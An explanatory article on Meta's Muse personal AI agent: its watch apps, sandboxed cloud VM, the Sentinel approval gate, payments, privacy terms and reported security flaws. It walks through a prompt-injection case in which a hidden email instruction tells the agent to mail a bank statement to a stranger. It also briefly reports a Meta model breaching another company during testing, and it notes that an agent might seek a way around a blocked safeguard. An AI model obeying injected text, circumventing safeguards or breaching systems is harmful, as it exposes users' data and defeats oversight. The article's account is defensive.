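# Meta's Muse AI agent on Apple Watch and Wear OS

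## Background: AI agents and smartwatch apps

Muse is a personal AI agent from Meta that carries out tasks in a person's email, calendar, shopping and other online accounts. Meta launched it in the United States on 8 September 2026 and extended it to the Apple Watch and to watches that run Wear OS, Google's smartwatch operating system, on 9 November, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Extends Muse AI Agent to Smartwatches With Voice and Text Access* (2026). Users can text Muse from the wrist, dictate a message to it or call it and talk. Apple Watch owners can also put a shortcut to it on the watch face, as MacRumors reported in *Meta's Muse AI Agent Comes to Apple Watch* (2026). In Android Authority's *Your Wear OS watch can now run Meta's Muse AI agent*, Mehta (2026) described the watch as a remote control, on which the user makes requests and approves tasks while the agent runs elsewhere.

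### Chatbots and agents

Suppose someone has to move Thursday's lunch with a colleague to Friday. A chatbot can write a polite message proposing the change, but the person still has to paste it into an email, send it, check that Friday is free and move the appointment in the calendar. An agent given the same request looks up the appointment, checks Friday for a clash, moves the entry, finds the colleague's address and writes the email. It may ask for confirmation before sending it. The person only has to make the request and confirm the email, and both steps are short enough to do on a watch.

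"AI agent" has no settled definition. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Meta belongs, gives a workable one in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026): an agent is a system that uses external tools to perform tasks on a user's behalf. Agents and chatbots overlap, since many chatbots now run code or connect to other services, and the Forum counts those as agents too. In practice, the difference is how much the software does before a person has to step in. By that measure, Muse is much closer to an agent than to a chatbot. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* describes it as more proactive and longer-running than a typical chatbot, and Meta's launch announcement, *Introducing Muse*, promises that it keeps working after the user closes the app.

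### What an agent needs in order to act

The core of an agent is a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to produce text in response to text. The model cannot open a calendar by itself, so engineers surround it with ordinary software called a harness. The harness gives the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model then produces an instruction, such as to search the calendar for Thursday. The harness runs the search and adds the result to the model's next input, and the model produces another instruction. This loop repeats, perhaps half a dozen times to move a lunch, until the task is finished or a step needs the user's consent.

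Many of those tools reach the user's accounts through connectors, which link the agent to outside services such as email or a calendar. Tarek Sheasha, a vice president at Meta's AI laboratory, writes in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026) that Meta made them using the interfaces each service offers to other programs. Meta then wrote detailed instructions for Muse on how to use them. If a website has no connector, Muse can open a browser and fill in the forms as a person would. SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026) lists financial, health and smart-home apps alongside email and calendars among the accounts Muse can reach, and notes that this is far more than Facebook or Instagram can access.

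An agent can have limited access to an account. For example, a user might reasonably let it read a calendar to check whether Friday is free, but not change the calendar to move a lunch. Axios reports that Muse's permissions can be even narrower, covering only one task, one transaction or a set period.

An agent also needs memory, meaning stored notes that carry over from one conversation to the next. Without them, the user would have to explain each time which colleague "Sam" is. In Meta's example of a dinner party, Muse recalls the guests' dietary restrictions before it sends the invitations. But the Frontier Model Forum warns that once a false item gets into an agent's memory, the agent can keep acting on it long after the original source has disappeared.

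Muse runs on a virtual machine (VM), a computer simulated in software. One physical server can host many VMs, each with its own operating system and files, and the software that runs them keeps them separate. Every Muse user gets a VM in Meta's cloud with a browser and, according to Sheasha, enough storage and processing power to compile code and run several jobs at once. A task can continue while the user's phone is off because the VM is in the cloud. The separation between VMs also limits the damage when something goes wrong, since an agent confined to its own VM cannot reach files stored elsewhere.

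Confining an agent to a virtual machine does not stop it from affecting the outside world, for example by sending an email through a connector or making a purchase. For such actions, the main protection is the user's consent.

### Approval requests and prompt injection

An approval request asks the user to allow or refuse an action before the agent takes it. Muse sends one before it emails someone or buys something. Part of the purpose is to catch mistakes that happen without an attacker, as in a case Axios recalls. Summer Yue, a Meta employee, gave another agent, OpenClaw, access to her email, and it deleted files from her Mac. Her post about it went viral.

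The other purpose is to stop attacks, especially prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads to get the system to follow them. Language models are vulnerable because they receive both the user's request and the contents of a stranger's email as text, and they have no reliable way to tell instructions from other content. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an email agent whose user receives a message from an unknown sender. Hidden instructions in the message tell the agent to collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The agent reads the message when the user simply asks for a summary of the day's mail. The same trick might make a chatbot with no tools give a strange answer, but it can make an agent leak data.

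Better training reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, which covers the first version of the model family behind Muse, acknowledges that the model, like many competing models, is susceptible to prompt injection when it acts as an agent. Sheasha also assumes that any agent will make mistakes and will sometimes be attacked through the data it reads, so Meta designed the surrounding system to limit the harm.

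As a rule of thumb, security researchers consider an agent most exposed when it has access to private data, reads content from untrusted sources and can communicate with the outside world, a combination they call the "lethal trifecta". The Frontier Model Forum discusses a proposal to forbid any agent from having all three at once. In the email example, an agent that could write only to approved recipients could not forward the stolen messages to a stranger. But a general-purpose personal assistant is hard to build under that rule, because its inbox is private, anyone can write to it, and answering mail is much of its purpose. Such an agent has to rely on checks outside the model, some of which end with a question to the user.

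The protection an approval request gives depends on whether the user reads it. People who see many requests start to tap "allow" by reflex, and the Frontier Model Forum worries that such confirmations create only an illusion of oversight. Meta's executives told Axios they shared this concern. They responded by requiring approval for the more sensitive actions and letting lower-risk ones go ahead once the user has authorised them. Even a careful user can judge only what is on the display. For an email, that means at least the recipient and the text, which fit easily on a phone.

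### What a smartwatch app can do

A watch has much less room. Apple lists the display area of its current Apple Watch Series 12 as 970 square millimetres in the smaller size and 1,196 in the larger. The smaller display is about 3 centimetres wide and 3.5 high. Apple's *watchOS Pathway*, a guide for developers, warns that people may glance at the screen for only a few seconds and advises developers to put crucial information first. Google tells Wear OS developers to focus on a few tasks that users can complete within seconds.

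Typing on such a screen is slow, but the Series 12 has a microphone and a speaker, so speech can replace much of the typing. Dictation turns spoken words into a text message. A voice call requires no reading, but it is a poor way to check a long email before sending it.

Watch apps also offer complications and notifications, which appear outside the app itself. A complication is a small element on a watch face that shows information or opens an app. It might display the current air quality or start a workout with one tap. Notifications can include buttons, as in Apple's example of a ride-sharing app that adds a "Contact Driver" button to the message it sends after a booking. An approval request would suit this format well because it is a short message with two possible answers.

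Battery life limits nearly everything else about a watch. The Series 12 runs for up to 24 hours of normal use in a case under a centimetre thick, and a watch saves power by doing as little as possible. Google's *Communicate directly over a network on standalone devices* explains that a Wear OS watch generally routes its internet traffic through a phone while the two are connected by Bluetooth. When the phone is out of reach, the watch uses Wi-Fi or, if it has the hardware, a mobile network. Those radios may be off to save power, so connecting can take a moment. Wear OS can also postpone an app's background tasks once the screen has been off for a while, so a watch is poorly suited to running a job that takes an hour.

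Google's *Standalone versus non-standalone Wear OS apps* cautions that some watches may get only 4 kilobytes per second over Bluetooth Low Energy. At that speed, a 200-character text message would arrive almost at once, but a 2-megabyte photograph would take more than eight minutes. Uncompressed telephone-quality speech needs about 8 kilobytes per second, so a call would require compression or a faster connection. Wear OS lets apps request Wi-Fi when they need more capacity.

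Because of these limits, many watch apps leave demanding work to another device. A companion app is a watch app that relies on a phone app or a remote service for most of its work, though Apple and Google often use "companion" for the phone app instead. Google calls a watch app standalone if its core features work without a phone app. Its app store does not offer non-standalone apps to watches without a paired phone.

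A smartwatch app can work without a phone and still depend on a remote server. For example, Apple's AI workout coach, Workout Buddy, now works without an iPhone nearby, but only if the watch has Wi-Fi or a mobile connection, according to the5krunner's *Apple Watch Series 12*. Runners who leave their phone at home would therefore benefit from knowing which connection an AI feature needs.

### Why the model runs on a server

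Some AI runs on watches, mostly small models that interpret signals such as heart rate. *HiMAE* (2025), a paper about one such model, estimates that a modern smartwatch can store and run models of up to about 50 megabytes. It adds that models above roughly 10 megabytes may run more slowly and use more energy.

Language models are far larger. Researchers disagree about what counts as a "small" one, but published definitions set the upper limit at around 5 to 10 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, as *Collaborative Language Models for Semantic IoT Data Processing* (2026) notes. Even when heavily compressed to half a byte per parameter, a 5-billion-parameter model takes up 2.5 gigabytes, 50 times the larger of the two watch limits. The estimate in *HiMAE* is a year old and concerns models that must process sensor data in real time, so it may be too strict for an assistant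 that answers a few questions a day. Even if the limit were ten times higher, the language model would still be five times too big.

Phones and laptops have more memory than watches, but they also struggle to run AI models locally. The Irish Times' *Will the world trust Zuckerberg on personalised AI* (2026) said in August that Muse Glimmer, Meta's model for local use, needed more memory than typical consumer machines have. For health monitoring, *Large language models in medical time series analysis* (2026) recommends a compromise in which a small model on the device handles routine signals and calls on a larger one only for unusual or difficult cases.

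An agent would still need an internet connection if its model ran on the watch, because the calendar, mailbox and shops it uses are online. It may also have to work for hours, including while the watch is charging. Muse therefore runs in Meta's cloud, and the phone is only another way to reach it. Mehta describes the watch as a control hub for tasks on the phone, but according to Sheasha, the phone apps are also clients that connect directly to the user's virtual machine.

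*Collaborative Language Models for Semantic IoT Data Processing* lists three drawbacks of running the model remotely: delay, the cost of operating the servers, and the loss of privacy when sensitive data leaves the user's surroundings. A watch without a connection also cannot send a new request or show a new approval request. A task that needs the user's answer has to wait until the watch is back online or the user picks up a phone.

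## September 2026: how Muse was launched and how it works

### From Muse Spark to a personal agent

Meta developed Muse and its underlying model in parallel. Sheasha writes that employees had been working on the agent and using it since early 2026, and Meta released the first Muse Spark model in April. The agent's internal name, Hatch, still appears in Muse's code. According to SiliconANGLE, employees let it operate other companies' apps and browse the internet for them. Sheasha recalls that the team had never before given unattended software access to their inboxes, calendars and a command line, and admits that it did not always go to plan.

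Muse Spark 1.3 followed on 2 September. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* reports Meta's claim that the update was significantly better at coding and agent tasks. Alexandr Wang, the company's chief AI officer, said the changes would help with personal agents that run around the clock. Meta held back a "max reasoning" version for more safety testing. It had some reason for caution, since one of its models had breached another company during a test after a contractor gave the model internet access. Wang told Axios that Meta had increased its spending on safety but had not needed to pause any work.

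Six days later, on 8 September, Meta launched Muse in the United States. The launch announcement gives no version number for the model, though it calls Muse Spark Meta's most capable to date, which points to 1.3. Sheasha lists the skills that Meta concentrated on in training:

- using unfamiliar tools without worked examples
- handling very long inputs
- following instructions over many steps while staying alert to prompt injection
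- coordinating several agents at once

In October, Meta added another group of models, Muse Wonder. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the models help agents remember details and work through complex tasks.

### Tasks and prices

At launch, Muse was available on iPhones and Android phones, on the web and in WhatsApp. Meta promised support for its AI glasses later. The tasks Meta advertised range from errands to projects that last for weeks. Muse can send an email, book a flight or reserve a table, and it can also try to sell a car for a better price, negotiate a lower bill or keep adjusting a training plan as the user's circumstances change. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* (2026) adds that it can produce documents and small interactive tools such as a spending tracker.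 For larger jobs, Muse can start several subagents, which are copies of an agent that each do part of the work.

Whether a task succeeds can depend on companies that have not agreed to take part. Resy, a restaurant booking service, has said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, Axios reports. Meta launched Muse in the United Kingdom in November with partners including Currys, Marks & Spencer, Trainline and easyJet, but even an official partnership may not give Muse special access. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) found that customers of some partners can connect an account so that Muse can look up a booking or reorder something. With other partners, Muse just uses the retailer's website in a browser.

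Muse has a free tier and two subscriptions, Power at $20 a month and Maximum at $100. Wang told Axios that the free tier should be enough for the vast majority of users. *Meta's new motto* (Fried, 2026) quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promising "a huge number of tokens", the fragments of text that AI companies count to measure use. Neither statement specifies how many tasks are free. Even a figure in tokens would be hard to interpret, because an agent feeds the result of every step back into the model. A ten-minute search through awkward websites could use far more tokens than a long conversation.

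Muse has no advertising. Zuckerberg expects to make money over time from a small fee on transactions, and Wang said subscriptions help pay for the computing that heavy users need. The fee would give Meta a financial interest in Muse buying things, which makes it more important who approves a purchase.

### The agent's compartment

Meta's Muse Secure VM is a virtual machine that holds one user's Muse, data and credentials. Meta split the machine in two so that an attacker who hijacked the agent would not also control the software meant to restrain it. Sheasha suggests picturing two isolated security domains on one computer, with the agent confined to one of them.

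Meta calls the agent's side the runtime cell. It contains the harness, the user's working files and the tools Muse runs. The cell is a Linux container, a group of programs that share the core of the operating system with the rest of the machine but have their own file system. Muse can act as the administrator inside the cell, so it can install software or compile a program it has just written. Outside the cell, this administrator account has only an ordinary user's rights.

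Meta also restricts which operating system functions programs in the cell can use. They lack the privileges to inspect other running programs at will or reconfigure the network. Without these limits, a hijacked agent might be able to tamper with the software that supervises it or reroute its messages.

That supervising software runs on the same virtual machine but outside the cell. According to XenoSpectrum's *MetaのAI「Muse」は一人1台のクラウドPCで動く* (2026), it includes Sentinel, a service that manages credentials and a database of past work. Even if a malicious web page tricks Muse into following its instructions, the agent should not be able to rewrite the safeguards or reach the real passwords.

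A set of safety models also runs outside the cell. These are separate AI models and classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as "suspicious" and "harmless". They check the main model's inputs and outputs, while Sentinel checks the actions that would follow. According to Sheasha, the safety models are there to spot threats such as prompt injection and to control "frontier risk", the industry's term for severe dangers from the most capable models.

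Most of this description comes from Meta, but at least one user has confirmed parts of it. XenoSpectrum reports that Rohan Adwankar examined the environment Meta had assigned to his account and found a container of the type Meta describes, running inside a virtual machine. This is good evidence that the layers exist but weaker evidence that they would withstand an attack, and it comes from a single account.

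Adwankar's machine had two virtual processors, 7.7 gibibytes of memory and about 100 gigabytes of persistent storage. Another user found the same processor and memory figures. This is roughly equivalent to a modest laptop and is enough for sorting files or running small programs. Meta has not promised these specifications or said how the machines perform at busy times or whether subscribers get bigger ones.

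Adwankar also saw Meta replace the virtual machine during a system update and attach the old storage to the new one. "Your own computer" is a slightly loose description, because the user keeps the data and the working environment but Meta can replace the machine they run on.

### What runs outside the virtual machine

The main model runs outside the virtual machine. Adwankar found no graphics processor, the type of chip that normally runs large models, and Sheasha confirms that the virtual machine sends out data for inference, the step in which a model turns input into output. To summarise an email, the model needs the email's text, so some private data must leave the machine in ordinary use. Meta says it limits this data, and that it also sends some telemetry, which is technical information about how the system is running.

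The browser is also more separate than the launch announcement implies. According to XenoSpectrum, it runs in another virtualised environment, which Muse reaches through an intermediary service. The part of Muse that operates websites receives the information it needs to use a page, but it cannot run arbitrary code there. Web pages are among the least trustworthy things an agent reads, so keeping them away from the user's files makes sense. GeekRadar notes that the user can watch the browser session, take it over or stop the task.

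Later in September, Meta announced that Muse could also operate apps on a user's Mac. As XenoSpectrum points out, the Mac and the virtual machine are separate environments, so confining Muse in the cloud does little to protect files on the Mac. Users who want to keep the virtual machine's isolation have a reason to leave the Mac feature off.

### Credentials, connectors and apps

Muse has to log in to accounts without access to the passwords. Meta puts the credentials a user provides into secure storage, including passwords typed into Muse's browser. The Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi describes the use of surrogate tokens, which stand in for the real credentials. In systems of this type, the agent makes a request with the token, and a trusted service replaces it with the real credential before forwarding the request. Someone who tricked the agent into revealing its credentials would get only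 the token, which doesn't work anywhere else.

An agent that cannot read a mailbox's password may still be able to misuse the account by sending mail from it. Permission to read email but not send it guards against this, and users can later withdraw access or disconnect the service.

Meta's first connectors cover Instagram, Facebook and outside services, and Sheasha mentions cars among the things Muse can reach. If a service has no ready-made connector but offers an interface for other programs, Muse can write a connector itself. Sentinel matters more for these connectors because Meta hasn't tested them, and everything they send still has to pass through Sentinel.

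The user's own apps instead connect directly to the virtual machine, so software outside the runtime cell can send the user a question without going through the agent.

### How Sentinel handles an action

Sentinel is a separate program that checks everything Muse tries to send to the internet. When Muse proposes an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or refers it to the user, according to Axios.

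The result depends on the permissions the user has given and on how sensitive the action is. If a user has let Muse read a calendar, a request to look up Friday's appointments is low-risk and permitted, so it should go through without a prompt. Deleting one of those appointments would go beyond the permission, so Sentinel may block it. Sending an email or buying something is sensitive even if the user has connected the necessary accounts, so Sentinel stops the action and prompts the user. According to Mathrubhumi, Sentinel also halts money transfers.

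Permission for a single task or a limited period means fewer questions, because the user can approve a batch of similar small actions once without approving them permanently.

Sentinel runs outside the runtime cell and asks the user for approval directly, so the model cannot answer on the user's behalf. Sheasha states that the agent cannot override Sentinel. If the model instead asked for approval in the chat and reported the reply, an attacker who influenced it could make it describe a dangerous email as routine, report a yes that the user never gave, or skip the question. Even without an attacker, the model might misread "fine, but not yet" as consent.

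Muse also keeps a log of what it has done and what it plans to do, and GeekRadar reports that the log covers permissions too. The log is most useful for actions that Sentinel allows without asking the user. A user who finds an unexpected entry can withdraw the permission behind it. But withdrawing a permission cannot unsend an email, so the log is a poor substitute for asking the user first.

### An email with a hidden instruction

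Suppose a user, Maria, asks Muse to summarise her email every morning and has allowed it to read and send messages. A stranger then emails her about a parcel and hides an instruction in the message for Muse to find her latest bank statement and send it to an address she has never seen.

Muse fetches the message through the email connector, and the harness adds the text to the model's next input. The safety models inspect that input first and may catch the attack. If they miss it, the main model may still ignore the instruction, because Meta trained it to treat such text with caution. If either defense works, Maria can get her summary without being told about the attack.

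If the model obeys the attacker, it searches the mailbox and finds the bank statement. Muse then has to email the statement to the outside address, and that request goes to Sentinel. Sending is a sensitive action, so Sentinel holds the email and asks Maria for approval. She had asked for a summary of her mail, so a request to send a bank statement to a stranger is unexpected. If she refuses, the statement stays in her mailbox.

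Sentinel is therefore the part that should limit the damage. It only has to detect that an email is about to be sent, without identifying the hidden instruction. This is the main strength of the design, because attackers can word an instruction in endless ways, which makes spotting every malicious sentence much harder than detecting an outgoing email.

The other parts limit what else the attacker could gain. The model never had Maria's email password, so it cannot reveal the password. The agent is confined to the runtime cell, which should prevent it from switching Sentinel off, and other people's agents run on other virtual machines. If Maria had given Muse read-only access to her mail, the better setting for a daily summary, Sentinel could have blocked the email without asking her.

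The weak point in this example is Maria's attention. If she has already approved eight harmless emails that morning, she may approve the ninth without looking at the address. Sentinel also does not check whether a summary is accurate, so she should still open any message that matters.

### Payment through Link

Purchases have extra protection. At launch, Muse could pay with Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe. If a user asks for running shoes in time for a birthday, for example, Muse compares shops, checks sizes and delivery dates, and prepares an order, but it needs the user's approval at checkout. Link then generates a virtual card for Muse to pay with. According to GeekRadar, this card works only for the approved purchase, and Muse never receives the user's real card number.

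The virtual card number is of very little use to a thief, whether it leaks from the shop or from the agent, because it covers one purchase that the user has already agreed to. Someone who obtains an ordinary card number may be able to use it until the bank notices. According to TechRepublic, the shop does not receive the user's real card details.

Meta requires a separate approval for every purchase, even if the user has connected the shop and saved a payment method. A standing request, such as asking Muse to keep looking for a gift for days, does not authorise Muse to buy one.

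The virtual card does not detect mistakes in an order. GeekRadar gives the example of shoes in the wrong size, which may cost the same as the right ones. The user has to check the item, seller and delivery date when the request arrives, while a mistake can still be corrected by editing the basket. After the purchase, Link's protections cover lost or damaged items, price drops and returns without a fee, but only on eligible purchases.

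Meta also promised support for Shop Pay, which uses the payment and delivery details a shopper has stored with the e-commerce company Shopify. This support was available by the British launch. A third promised addition, the password manager 1Password, would let Muse use a person's existing logins.

### Privacy terms

Meta says that it does not share users' conversations with Muse, or the data in their virtual machines, with its advertising systems. This is a considerable promise because Meta earns most of its revenue from targeted advertising. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* notes that the promise is a policy Meta can revoke. The way the virtual machine works would not prevent such a change.

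By default, Meta keeps people's interactions with Muse out of its advertising systems but may use them to train its AI models. Users who object have to turn the training setting off themselves. Fried adds that some of Muse's privacy terms do not apply to Meta AI, the company's chatbot, when people use it through Facebook, Instagram or its own app, so a choice made in one place may not carry over to the others.

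Users can tell Muse to forget particular things it has learned, and XenoSpectrum reports that they can view, edit and download the files and memories on their virtual machine. Meta backs up this data continuously.

These settings don't control whether Meta itself can access the data. TechRepublic, citing WIRED, reports that Meta acknowledges it can technically access the contents of a Muse Secure VM, although company policy forbids access to users' Muse data. The virtual machine protects users from one another and from a misbehaving agent, but it runs on Meta's servers. Users with a mailbox, bank details and health data in one place have to trust Meta to follow its own rules and keep them in force.

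### Muse Confidential VM

Meta's proposed remedy is Muse Confidential VM, a version that would encrypt the whole virtual machine, including the user's data and conversations with Muse, with a key that only the user holds. Zuckerberg had set out the idea in an essay in August, when he called for personal agents to have a private mode that even the company providing them cannot see into.

This is harder than encrypting a file, because an ordinary computer has to decrypt data before working on it, and whoever runs the computer can in principle read the data at that moment. Some server processors avoid this by keeping a virtual machine's memory encrypted while it is in use, which is called confidential computing. The product's name suggests that Meta intends something similar, though the launch announcement does not describe the technology. Meta has some experience with the problem, as it already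 offers a feature called "private processing" for AI in WhatsApp.

How well the new version protects users' data will depend on how Meta handles the model and the key. The model runs outside the virtual machine, so if Muse sends an email's text to ordinary servers for a summary, encrypting the virtual machine does not keep that text private. Meta will have to protect the servers that run the model as well. Muse also works while the user's phone is off, so the virtual machine needs some way to use the data when the key's owner is absent, without giving Meta the same ability.

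If Meta solves both problems, its promise not to look at the data would no longer depend on policy alone. The change would help much less against prompt injection, because Muse would still read strangers' emails inside the encrypted machine and could still act on them. It would therefore need Sentinel and approval requests just as much as before.

Meta said the confidential version would arrive "later this year", and in late September Fried still described it as coming soon. There was no sign of a release by early December 2026. Until it is released, all Muse users use the ordinary Secure VM.

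### The bug bounty

Before the launch, Meta tested Muse on its own employees and had teams attack it. It also ran a private bug bounty, a programme that pays outside researchers for reporting security flaws. On 8 September it opened the programme to everyone. Meta pays up to $300,000 for a valid report, and up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects a single user.

The second figure, a separate reward for prompt injection, suggests that Meta does not think it has solved the problem. The large sums also give researchers a reason to take what they find to Meta instead of selling it to someone who would exploit it. Within weeks, the programme produced a serious report from an outside researcher, who found a flaw that could have given an attacker access to a user's virtual machine, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability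 Found* (2026).

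## September and October 2026: early use and security flaws

### Downloads and daily use

Muse started slowly. By 11 September, iPhone owners in the United States had downloaded it about 83,000 times, according to Sunil (2026) in *Meta’s Muse AI assistant tops 83,000 US iOS downloads after launch*. That was enough for second place in the App Store's charts. A week later, Muse took first place among free iPhone apps in the country, as Hall (2026) reported in *Meta's new Muse AI agent app overtakes ChatGPT as top iPhone app*. Sensor Tower, which estimates app use, put total downloads at 2.5 million in the first 13 days, according to Columbus (2026) in *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility*.

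Ammon News' *Meta's Muse hits 10M US downloads in 40 days* (2026) gives a later Sensor Tower estimate of 10.9 million downloads in the first 40 days, 10.2 million of them in the United States. Average daily downloads rose from about 190,000 in the first 13 days to about 310,000 over the next 27. Only 11 other apps have reached 10 million US downloads in their first 40 days, all of them games except Disney+ and Threads, Meta's text-based social network.

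Meta paid for part of this growth. Sensor Tower estimates that Muse accounted for 39% of the company's advertising spending in October, up from 23% in September. Meta can also promote Muse to the 3.6 billion people who use its other apps every day. The downloads are therefore weak evidence that people find Muse useful.

Retention, the share of new users who still use an app after a set time, is better evidence. In the United States, Muse kept 30% of its users after seven days and 23% after 14, compared with averages of 19% and 16% for competitors such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Muse's lead may partly reflect its newness, since an app's first users tend to be keen. Heavy advertising often has the opposite effect on retention, because it attracts people with only a passing interest, who leave quickly.

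The app first reached 2.5 million daily users on 16 October, up 15% from a week earlier and equal to about a quarter of its downloads by then. Daily app use may understate how much people rely on Muse, though, because it can work for hours without anyone opening the app and also takes requests through WhatsApp and the web.

Zuckerberg told investors on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts, according to *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026). Setting up an account takes more effort than downloading an app, but the figure doesn't show whether people connected a mailbox or gave Muse a task. Muse had therefore reached Canada before its British launch in November, though only about 700,000 of its 10.9 million downloads came from outside the United States.

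### What reviewers found

Early reviewers found Muse easy to start using. *How to get started with Meta's new AI agent, Muse* (Bell, 2026) reports very little learning curve after a few days of testing. In *I tried Meta Muse for a week*, Radochia (2026), who writes for Android Authority, attributes this to the design. A cartoon mascot introduces the agent's functions to new users in a text conversation, instead of leaving them with an empty text box. Radochia replaced the mascot with an orange cat called Lotus.

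Radochia's most useful tasks were regular searches. Every couple of hours, Muse looked for news on a list of subjects and sent a selection of articles. Twice a day, it searched eBay for vintage electronics such as Palm organisers and Apple PowerBooks. The first eBay results included items in bad condition or of the wrong kind. Radochia then told Muse to include only items that were new in their box or in excellent condition, put the newest listings first and leave out auctions without a fixed price. After that, the search worked well and saved Radochia about half an hour each evening.

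Muse also searched Radochia's Gmail inbox for messages from public relations agencies offering products to review. It found an important one that Radochia had missed, and tracked which offers had been answered and how the agencies replied.

All this used about 6% of the free weekly allowance per day, or a little over 40% a week. The $20 subscription provides 500 million tokens a week and the $100 one provides 3 billion. This is only one person's usage, but it supports Meta's claim that the free tier is enough for ordinary errands, even with several searches running on a schedule.

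Columbus, writing for VentureBeat, tested Muse on office tasks. A 79-word request produced a working app for tracking business deals, with a table and colour-coded stages. Six further requests added features such as data import and a briefing. The app rejected invalid numbers with an error message and left blank fields blank instead of treating them as zero, which could have distorted its totals. In a separate test, Muse took nine seconds to add a row to a live Google spreadsheet.

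Other coverage was also fairly positive. In *I used Muse to automate 10 tasks, from reminders to trip alerts*, Tom's Guide was enthusiastic about how well Muse handled the tasks. The News International's *Meta’s Muse AI took over real life tasks, here’s where it failed* (2026) noted that Muse was better received than Meta's earlier AI products, including Vibes, a largely forgotten video generator.

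Most of Radochia's tasks involved finding and sorting information. A bad eBay search result wastes only a few seconds, but a bad purchase wastes money, and Radochia was still unsure about letting an AI buy things. In *4 major reasons you won’t catch me using Meta’s Muse*, Grush (2026), also of Android Authority, refused to use Muse at all. Grush likes the idea of an AI that works in the background, but argues that greater autonomy brings more chances for mistakes and security problems. A week of successful searches doesn't rule out such problems, because the most serious errors may be rare.

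### The Muse Wonder models

The models Meta added in October are Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. According to Pogorelec, their Active Memory feature carries details from one conversation to the next and retrieves them when relevant, while Active Focus lets the model keep working through difficulties by trying other approaches and recovering from errors.

Both features carry risks. Better memory makes an agent more useful, but the Frontier Model Forum's warning about false items in memory still applies. Persistence helps when a shop's website fails to load and the agent tries another shop, but it is a problem when a safeguard has blocked an action and the agent looks for a way around it.

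Meta's stated safeguards address some of this. The company trained the models not to share private information without permission and to refuse requests that would help someone cause harm, and designed them to ask for clarification and check with the user before important actions. But Meta acknowledges that the models still make factual errors and mistakes in multi-step reasoning, and it recommends that a person confirm any irreversible action first. A product that uses the models therefore still needs a check like Sentinel.

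Meta also assessed the models for severe risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, and humans losing control of AI systems. It could not rule out that the models, without safeguards, reached its high-risk threshold for chemical and biological misuse. With safeguards, it rated the remaining risk as moderate or lower in every area. These ratings offer little help in deciding whether to trust an agent with email, since an agent can pass all three assessments and still email the wrong person.

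It is unclear whether Muse runs on the Muse Wonder models. Meta reports leading results for the models on tests of personal agents, which gives it a reason to use them in Muse. However, in a statement on the third quarter quoted by Veiga, Zuckerberg lists Muse and Muse Wonder as separate launches, and Meta offers the models for general commercial and research use. The shared name is not good evidence either way, because Meta was already using "Muse" for its models before launching the agent.

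### Patrick Wardle's flaw in the Mac app

On 17 September, Meta released the Mac app, which can give Muse access to a user's files, Messages, Notes and Calendar. Four days later, the security researcher Patrick Wardle disclosed a flaw in the app. Wardle founded the Objective-See Foundation and previously worked for NASA and the US National Security Agency.

According to Columbus, the flaw let malware that was already running on a Mac steal an authentication token, a digital pass that the app uses to control the agent. The malware needed no special permission from the operating system. In his demonstration, Wardle used the hijacked session to locate an iPhone linked to Muse in Barcelona and make it start scanning for Bluetooth devices.

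Gonzales (2026) explains in *Meta Muse Flaw Exposed Mac Users* that the flaw made malware on a Mac even more dangerous because an attacker could abuse permissions the user had already granted to Muse. For example, malware that had no access to the user's messages might have reached them through the agent. The iPhone demonstration showed that the damage could also spread beyond the Mac.

Meta fixed the app within a day, and Wardle confirmed the fix on 22 September. Columbus reports no attacks that used the flaw. David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI laboratory, stressed that it was not a remote exploit, meaning that an attacker first had to get a program onto the Mac. Nobody could therefore have used this flaw alone to attack every Muse user at once. But Wardle pointed out that attackers can trick people into running such a program themselves. This is a common method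 of attack, so the requirement offered individual users only modest protection.

The flaw did not defeat Sentinel or the other protections in Meta's cloud, but an attacker with the token had less need to do so because the token already gave control of the agent. Columbus does not say whether an attacker could also have used the token to answer approval requests, which would have made those requests pointless.

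Columbus also found that, even after the fix, a company's security staff may have no central record when an employee installs Muse and connects it to a work mailbox or other business services. Muse's activity log is for the individual user, and VentureBeat found no equivalent for an IT department.

Some companies monitor OAuth, a common system for granting apps access to an account without sharing the password. But an employee can instead give Muse an API key, a secret code that lets one program use another, and controls that monitor only OAuth would miss that connection. VentureBeat used a personal Google account for its test, so it did not find out whether a company's other security tools would have detected Muse. Meta did not respond to VentureBeat's questions before publication.

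### Flaws in the cloud machine

The next two reports concerned Meta's cloud, where Muse stores most of its data about a user. On 25 September, the technology news site The Information reported the flaw an outside researcher had found through Meta's bug bounty. The flaw could have exposed sensitive personal information on a user's virtual machine, according to a Reuters summary in Deccan Chronicle. Meta responded by adding a clearer safety warning to Muse. It is unclear when the company fixed the flaw or whether anyone had exploited it.

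A warning can help people decide which accounts to connect, but it does not fix security flaws. Users cannot inspect a virtual machine for these flaws, so they depend on Meta and outside researchers to find them.

On 5 October, the news site 404 Media reported in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) that Meta's own engineers had found several other flaws shortly before the launch. In a virtual machine (VM) escape, a program breaks out of its virtual machine and reaches the host computer or other users' virtual machines. According to an employee and internal documents, at least one of the flaws could have let an ordinary Muse user reach sensitive databases inside Meta.

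Several of the flaws were in the Linux virtualisation software that Meta uses for Muse, and at least one was related to a vulnerability revealed in July. Meta reserves its highest bug bounty payment for an escape of this kind.

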